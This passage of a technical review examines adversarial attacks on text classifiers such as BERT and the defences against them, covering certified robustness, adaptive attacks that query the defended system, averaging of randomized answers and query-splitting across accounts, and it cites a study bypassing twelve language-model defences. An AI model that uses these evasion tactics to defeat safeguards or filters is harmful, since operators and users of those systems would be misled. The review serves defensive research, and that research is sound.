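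In the toy example, suppose Counter-Attack looks for a single word change that flips the label. It flags the attacked review, because changing "cosy" back to "warm" makes it positive. The attacker who continued until the total was −2.4 changed four words, and none of the single changes considered so far raises that total above zero. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that fooling the defence is probably easy when the attacker can move much further than ε.

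Counter-Attack also flags unaltered texts close to the boundary, such as "A warm film, flat in places and slow". If it searched with TextFooler, it would flag correctly labelled, unaltered texts at a rate equal to TextFooler's success rate, which is about 80% for the BERT news classifier in Li and colleagues' benchmark. Adversarial training with FreeLB++ would reduce this to about 46%, still far too many for human reviewers. Marro and Lombardi present the method as a complement to robust training. Its guarantee is of little use to an operator whose classifier is easy to attack.

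Using TextFooler would also weaken the guarantee, because a search that finds nothing does not prove that no attack exists. Fast attacks came close to an exact search on small image classifiers. When Marro and Lombardi ran a pool of seven such attacks on handwritten digits and small photographs, the average distance they found to the nearest adversarial image was only 2% to 5% too large. These networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, while BERT has over 100 million.

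### Certificates from hidden words

A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every text within r edits of the one it received. The largest such r is the certified radius. If an attacker made at most r edits, the proof covers the original text, so the classifier would have given it the same label. The operator can establish this without knowing the true label or whether an attack took place, but the label may be wrong for both texts.

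Random masking, described earlier as a repair method, can provide certificates. Zeng and colleagues' RanMASK hides most of the words in thousands of copies of a text and takes a majority vote. Copies in which none of the attacker's words are visible look exactly the same before and after the attack, so their votes cannot change. If a text has n words, each copy shows m of them and the attacker changes d, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

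Δ = 1 − C(n − d, m) / C(n, m).

The label cannot change if p − Δ > 0.5, where p is the winning class's share of the votes and Δ is the largest share the attacker can change. In a 40-word text with four words visible in each copy, an attacker who changes five words can change at most 42.7% of the votes. If "sports" starts with 95%, it keeps at least 52.3%. With six changed words, that minimum falls to 45.7%, so the certified radius is five words.

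Zeng and colleagues replace Δ with β × Δ, where β is the share of the affected copies that voted for the winning class before the attack. This gives larger radii, since an attacker cannot take away votes that the class never had. However, β depends on which words the attacker changes. They estimate it from randomly chosen words instead of the worst case, so their radii are close estimates rather than strict guarantees.

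The published radii also appear to be one word too high, because the procedure Zeng and colleagues print increases d until their condition fails and then returns the value that failed. For SST-2, they report a radius of one word with 20% of the words hidden. A changed word is then visible in 80% of the copies, so the condition cannot hold even if the vote is unanimous. The table shows the median radius, which at least half of the test texts reach when misclassified texts count as failures, both as reported and with one word subtracted.

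| Texts | Words hidden | Clean accuracy | Median radius, reported | Median radius, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| | 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| | 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 2 |
| | 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 4 |
| SST-2 | 30% | 92.4% | 1 | 0 |
| | 70% | 83.3% | 2 | 1 |
| | 80% | 81.4% | 2 | 1 |
| | 90% | 49.6% | none | none |

Gietz and Kalita followed a similar procedure for MaskPure, which refills the hidden words. With 60% of the words hidden, they report 94.0% accuracy and a median radius of two words on AG News. That radius probably needs the same correction. Even without the correction, these radii are small compared with the number of words real attacks change. TextFooler changed 19 words in the consumer-prices item, more than any certificate in the table would cover.

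Zeng and colleagues explain the weak results on SST-2 using the example of a text whose only opinionated word is "love". If the defence hides more than half of the words in each copy of the text, most copies no longer contain "love".

A large radius would also be undesirable for such a text. A certified radius of one word for "A brilliant film" would guarantee that the classifier labels "A dreadful film" positive too. More generally, if two texts with different true labels differ in D words, the classifier cannot label both correctly with radii that add up to D or more. This is the overlap limit again, and it applies to every certificate that does not account for meaning.

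### Longer texts and other kinds of edit

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with the length of the text. If the average text has 200 words and the minimum rate is 90%, the program keeps about 20 words of either a 200-word or a 400-word text. Deleting words instead of masking them lets the certificate cover insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. The proof allows for an attacker who changes the rate by adding or removing words.

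On four collections of reviews, emails and news, this method raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average over earlier methods, while lowering clean accuracy by at most two percentage points. Huang and colleagues also report that the number of texts covered by the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to only about five more edits, because with 50,000 possible words and 200 positions, each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by up to 10 million. They acknowledge that edit distance is only a proxy for preserved meaning.

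Replacing words at random can reduce accuracy much more than masking does in the best masking results. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tests a classifier that takes both text and images. The classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 75.7% at a replacement rate of 10%, to 32.4% at 25% and to 3.8% at 50%. When the program randomised only words added at the end, accuracy was still 88.8% at the 50% rate, but the resulting certificate covers only attackers who append text.

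*CluCERT* tries to avoid such damage when certifying large language models. It fills the gaps with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning and counts only the votes of the largest group. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words, and the certified radius applies to this shortened text. An attacker who changes the full text might also change which words are kept, which the radius does not cover.

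### Certificates from synonym lists

A defender who knows the attacker's synonym list can certify much larger changes. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word with a random choice from a set of related words, classifies many versions of the text made this way and compares the votes. The random replacement removes every trace of an attacker's choice between "brilliant" and "brainy" if the two words have exactly the same set, but leaves some trace if their sets overlap only partly.

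Let q be the share of its set that a word has in common with its least similar synonym. If the attacker replaces R words, the vote share of any class changes by at most

1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R.

The label cannot change if the winning class leads by more than twice this amount. For example, if four replaceable words each have q = 0.95, the shares can change by at most 18.5 points, so a lead of 80% to 20% is safe. With ten such words, the shares can change by up to 40 points, and the same lead no longer guarantees that the label will stay the same.

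Larger sets overlap more, but the replacements are further from the original meaning. The table shows the effect on IMDb reviews for an older type of network. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted combination of synonyms.

| Maximum words per set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
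| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With sets of up to 1,000 words, the defence itself damages many reviews, and the attacker can do almost no further harm. BERT did better, with a certified accuracy of 87.35%, even though the attacker could replace every word that had a listed synonym. Without the defence, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 20.1%. On Amazon reviews, the older network reached only 24.9% certified accuracy, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier method.

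The guarantee covers only substitutions on the synonym list. Zeng and colleagues object that a defender cannot control which synonyms an attacker uses, and that some attacks generate them from context. RanMASK needs no list, but its certificates cover changes to only a few words.

### Certificates from the network's sensitivity

*S-GBT*, published in June 2026, describes a certificate that does not need random copies. It treats each word as a list of numbers and calculates how strongly the network's output can respond when they change. If M is the greatest possible slope and K the greatest possible curvature, changing a single number by δ moves the output by at most

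M|δ| + ½K|δ|².

With M = 2, K = 3 and δ = 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.215. If no permitted synonym can move the outputs far enough to change the winning class, the label is certain to stay the same. Training penalises large slopes and curvatures so that this guarantee holds for more texts.

The paper's main result is a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, but this is accuracy under one attack, PSO, and doesn't show how many labels the bound proves safe. The test included only texts that the network had labelled correctly before the attack. Since the network's clean accuracy was 63.3%, the result corresponds to about 57% of all texts. The best earlier method in the comparison has 72.8% clean accuracy and 67.3% under the same attack. If the 67.3% counts all texts, as seems likely, the earlier method is better.

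### Defenders who compute after the text arrives

The certificates based on random copies need thousands of classifications for each text, which raises the question of whether extra computation at test time can do something that a fixed classifier cannot. Gluch and colleagues compare a defender who publishes a fixed model with an active defender, who does more computation after seeing the attacker's inputs. They note that this computation could be part of the published model, as in the argument at the start of this section, if it fits within the model's size limit. If it doesn't fit, an active defender can be strictly stronger.

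The proof assumes that several cryptographic tools are secure and uses a specially constructed task. Each input encodes a stage of a long calculation that has no shortcut, and a correct answer is any stage that is far enough ahead. Encryption hides the stage in half of the inputs. The attacker creates encrypted inputs with a key that only the attacker holds, then feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions. Because the attacker can decrypt and check every answer, they can find an input on which the model fails, and the model cannot distinguish that input from easier ones.

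An active defender doesn't need to know the stage. The defender uses a form of encryption that allows calculation on encrypted data to carry the received calculation forward by the required number of steps. If training took S steps, this takes roughly √S more steps, ignoring a factor that depends on input size. For a million training steps, that is about 1,000 more.

The result does not extend directly to text classifiers because it concerns a task in which each input has many correct answers, and the defender can produce one by continuing a known calculation. A review has only one correct label, and no known procedure of this kind recovers it from the altered words.

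## When the attacker can query the defended system

In a static evaluation, the attacker searches for a text x′ with f(x′) ≠ y, and the defender then applies the repair T. In an adaptive evaluation, the defender commits to T first, and the attacker searches for an x′ with f(T(x′)) ≠ y. The attacker now checks each candidate after repair, so any text the search finds is one that T has already failed to repair.

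The toy dictionary defence reverses known substitutions one at a time and takes a vote over the labels of the resulting versions. An attacker who can query only the classifier stops at "A brainy and cosy film, sharp in places but slow", and the vote corrects the label. An attacker who can query the defended system sees that it still labels this text "positive" and goes on to replace "slow" with "sluggish".

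| Version | With "slow" | With "sluggish" |
|---|---|---|
| As received | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| "brainy" → "brilliant" | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| "brainy" → "clever" | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| "cosy" → "warm" | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Result of the vote | positive, 3 to 1 | negative, 3 to 1 |

The attacker defeats the defence with one more word, without needing to know how it works. The defender reports "negative" and never learns that the answer is wrong.

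### Static tests and adaptive ones

Results from images show how much the order of moves can matter. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences that take little computation on the web-page images that AI agents read. With JPEG compression or added noise, accuracy was about 40% against an attacker who did not know the defence. Against an attacker who took the defence into account, accuracy fell to 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

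For text, most of the stronger evidence comes from tests that fall between static and fully adaptive attacks. The tests of MaskPure, DiffuseDef, and Li, Song and Qiu's masking method let TextFooler query the whole defended system, but TextFooler is a general search method that was not designed to beat any of them. The June 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* found no published diffusion-based adaptive attack that had broken these defences. It attributes this to a lack of testing and says the defences "stand unaudited". For images, it lists an attack designed for the equivalent defence that lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on one dataset and 10 on another. Nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on the text defences since the survey.

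Experience with chatbots also suggests caution. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bypassed 12 defences of language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success near zero.

Chai and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the details of the detector, reasoning that a secure system should stay secure even then. They ran four existing attack programs against defended versions of a BERT model that detects rumours in social media posts of about 21 words. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

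| Defence | Character changes | Synonyms | Rewriting by a language model | Edits of several kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 58.3 | 43.6 | 75.0 |
| Hiding and refilling words | 52.4 | 63.5 | 43.7 | 73.8 |
| Random synonyms (SAFER) | 47.3 | 47.2 | 45.4 | 61.4 |
| Adversarial training | 50.6 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 63.4 |
| Repair by a language model | 19.4 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 34.5 |
| Several rewrites by a language model, scores averaged | 16.0 | 16.4 | 23.3 | 31.9 |

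The last row shows Chai and colleagues' own method. Both defences that rewrite posts with a language model did far better than the rest, including adversarial training. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that defences acting on the input are weaker. Hiding and refilling words hardly helped, which fits the earlier evidence that it works poorly on short texts. But none of the four attack programs was designed to find wordings that still work after rewriting, so the low figures could rise.

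### A defence that draws new samples

Rusert and Srinivasan tested Sample Shielding, a defence that classifies random samples of a text's words and takes a vote, against attackers who did and did not know about it. In both conditions, the attacker has an exact copy of the website's classifier, searches on that copy and submits only the final text. The attacker who doesn't know about the defence searches on the bare classifier, while the one who does adds Sample Shielding to the copy. The table shows BERT's accuracy before and after the TextFooler attack.

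| Attacker searches on | Text judged by | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended copy | Defended website | 86.8% → 74.4% | 94.5% → 75.5% |
| Defended copy | Defended website | 85% → 80% | 88% → 81% |
| Defended copy | The same copy, during the search | 81% → 18% | 88% → 48% |

Knowing the defence made the attack less effective. Across three classifiers, three collections and four attacks, the success rate was 13% to 36% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 0% to 15% when the attacker did. Measured on the attacker's own copy, it was 27% to 87%. (The first range slightly exaggerates the effect of the attack, because it also includes accuracy that the defence loses on ordinary text.)

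This happens because the attacker stops at the first wrong label, but the website draws new random samples when the text arrives. In effect, the defender makes one more move after the attacker has finished. Suppose each altered version of a review has a 5% chance of fooling a random set of samples. An attacker who tries 30 versions has a 79% chance of seeing at least one wrong label (1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79), but the chosen version still has only a 5% chance of fooling the website's new samples. The undefended classifier always gives the same text the same label, so an attacker who searches on it has to alter the text substantially before the label changes.

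When Rusert and Srinivasan repeated the sampling 100 times on the attacked IMDb reviews, accuracy was usually above 80% and never below 75%, so the defence's result was not due to a lucky sample. But the attacks they used treat a single wrong label as success. An attacker who expected random answers could test each promising text several times and continue until the classifier reliably mislabelled one. That would take more computation, as each answer from the defended copy already requires 30 classifications, but nobody can limit queries to a copy the attacker owns. A spammer could also send the same message repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts give a better than even chance that at least one does.

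RS&V kept 85.0% accuracy while TextFooler queried it, but this result also needs to be read with caution. TextFooler ranks words by small differences between scores, and RS&V makes the scores vary by drawing new random synonyms for every query. The test shows that this variation hinders a search designed for stable scores, but not how accurate RS&V's vote would remain against a search that allows for the variation.

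### Traces of the true label

Some tests favour the defender because they give the attack program the true label. The program pushes each input away from that label, so the direction of the push is a clue to the label. A defence that reverses the push can then seem to correct inputs that the classifier got wrong even before the attack.

Malik and colleagues measured this effect in August 2026 for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with descriptions. CLIP labelled 66.5% of unaltered images correctly. Earlier tests of similar defences had attacked every image, including the third that CLIP already mislabelled. Under that procedure, and with a strong enough correction, accuracy reached 73.5% under the weakest attack and 85.3% under the strongest. A defence that only undoes attacks should not raise accuracy above 66.5%, or work better against stronger attacks.

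At its peak, the correction gave the right label to about two-thirds of the images that CLIP had originally misclassified. It gave the right label to almost none of the same images when they had not been attacked first, so the information it used had come from the attack.

The toy classifier can reproduce the effect. Suppose a reader would call "A cosy film, sharp in places but slow" favourable, but the classifier gives it −0.6 and labels it negative. An attack program given the true label, "positive", replaces "sharp" with "cutting", which lowers the total to −1.7. A defence that estimates this shift of 1.1 and adds back twice that amount raises the total to +0.5, which counts as a successful repair in the experiment. A real attacker would leave the review alone because it is already mislabelled, so the defence would have no shift to reverse and the label would stay wrong.

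At the published settings of one earlier defence, the bias added between 0.5 and 4.5 percentage points, too little to explain most reported gains. It disappeared when Malik and colleagues attacked only images that CLIP had labelled correctly. *ATAC* (2025), which describes another defence for CLIP, also reports higher accuracy under attack than on clean images and suggests the same cause. A related problem appeared in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), where a network trained on one-step attacks became more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The paper recommends generating the attacks from the network's predicted label instead of the true one.

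The usual measures for text avoid the crude form of this bias because they count texts that the classifier originally got wrong as errors, whatever the defence does later. For texts it got right, the trace is legitimate evidence, because a real attacker also knows the true label and pushes away from it. The repair methods in "Using the classifier's own prediction in place of the true label" rely on this. An attacker who knew of such a defence could try to make the direction less obvious.

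### Giving the attacker less feedback

An operator who cannot find out the true label can still give the attacker less information, most simply by returning labels without scores. MaskPure gained about 30 points this way, but that was against TextFooler, which needs scores. A label-only attack such as TextHacker would probably reverse only part of that gain. Its search ends close to the decision boundary, where MaskPure's random copies can vote either way, so the attacker would have to leave more altered words in the text to succeed reliably.

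A defender can also keep returning scores but make them misleading. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) compares five such defences for a classifier of small photographs, using six attacks with at most 1,000 queries per image. The averages below are calculated from its results.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Average attack success | Highest attack success |
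|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.1% | 99.4% |
| Random noise added to the image | 1% | 51.3% | 82.9% |
| Random noise added to the scores | 0.6% | 42.1% | 68.6% |
| Scores multiplied by a random factor (RLS) | 0% | 27.0% | 51.8% |
| Scores distorted by a fixed rule (AAA) | 0.1% | 32.2% | 66.8% |
| Scores chosen to point the attacker the wrong way (GCD) | 0% | 19.5% | 38.6% |

GCD, the researchers' own method, keeps the classifier's top choice but alters the rest of the answer, so an attacker's change that seems to help often does not. Accuracy stays the same, but honest users get less reliable probabilities. In a test on larger photographs, the changes to the class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, so about 29 percentage points of probability moved from some classes to others. A customer who uses these probabilities to decide which cases a person should check could reasonably object.

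When a defence randomizes its answers, an attacker can submit the same input several times and average the results. Javeri and colleagues tried this with ten repeats, along with a second attack adapted to such defences, on 1,000 larger photographs. The more successful of the two worked on 36.2% of images against RLS, 40.5% against AAA and 30.1% against GCD. AAA had protected this classifier better than GCD against both unadapted versions of the underlying attack, so the ranking of two defences can depend on whether the attacker adapts to them.

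Evaluators can also remove the effect of randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that defences using diffusion models to clean images had 45.83% accuracy under attack in one re-evaluation and 16.8% in a later one that controlled the randomness. A real attacker usually cannot predict the random draws, so the lower figure is closer to a worst case than to a forecast of accuracy in practice. The drop still suggests that much of the apparent protection came from unpredictable answers rather than better classification.

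Randomness works best when combined with a limit on queries. If every repeat counts towards a limit of 1,000, an attacker who averages ten answers per input can test only 100 different inputs. But the limit does nothing against an attacker with a local copy of the system.

For text, a query limit would have to be very strict. With 100 queries and access only to labels, PivotAttack changed an undefended BERT classifier's label for nearly half of short reviews, but for fewer than a tenth of long ones. A limit of 100 protects long texts fairly well against an attacker who has prepared nothing in advance, but does little to protect short ones. It offers almost no protection against an attacker who has prepared a list of substitutions on a similar classifier, as Enhos and colleagues did. Their attack also seems to need only labels from the target, so hiding the scores would not slow it much.

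Rusert and Srinivasan argue that a website would notice hundreds of near-identical queries, which is plausible for TextFooler. But they did not measure how many attackers such a check would catch or how many honest users it would flag, and both figures matter more when the attacker needs only about 30 queries. An attacker could also split the queries across accounts.

A website that gives the attacker no feedback would still be exposed. In the first Sample Shielding condition, the attacker gets no feedback, prepares each text on an undefended copy of the classifier and submits it once. Between 13% and 36% of these attacks succeeded. Assuming an exact copy favors the attacker, because most attackers would have to use a different classifier, and their success would depend on how closely it resembled the target.

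Withholding feedback makes the two sides more equal by taking information from the attacker. It gives the defender none.

### One success against every case

Researchers also hold attacks and defences to different standards. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, a position paper from May 2026, argues that an attack paper only has to show that a failure exists, while readers take a defence paper to claim that no attack works. No number of failed attacks can prove that claim, because a single successful one would refute it.

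This difference would remain even if neither side received any feedback. Khan and P's sanitiser stopped about 82% of attacks on average across unfamiliar edits, but it stopped all 34 edits for only about 16% of items. Both figures describe the same sanitiser with the same information. An attacker who can send all 34 versions of an item does not need to know which one worked.

If an attack counted as successful only when it flipped the classifier's label on every text in a collection, TextFooler would fail on IMDb, where it left about 1% of reviews correctly labelled in several experiments. But its user would still know which reviews it had flipped, and the defender would still not know which of the classifier's answers were wrong.

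The strict standard is reasonable where one failure does serious harm or where attackers can retry with little effort. For a site that averages thousands of reviews, the share of attacks that succeed may matter more than whether any attack can succeed.

The position paper also argues that the double standard discourages work on defence. Among the papers cited by 16 reviews of AI security, it counts 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The most lopsided review cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, partly because its subject was the evaluation of attacks that work mainly through queries or transfer. In the same data, defence papers slightly outnumber attack papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the largest machine-learning conferences.

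The paper considers the objection that a field has to learn how systems fail before it can protect them. It argues that the gap widened as the field grew, which is hard to explain as a passing need for exploration. The objection is reasonable for defences that repair text, though, because the June 2026 survey lists three such defences and no attack designed to break any of them. For anyone who wants to rely on one of these defences, the most useful next step may be to try seriously to defeat it.
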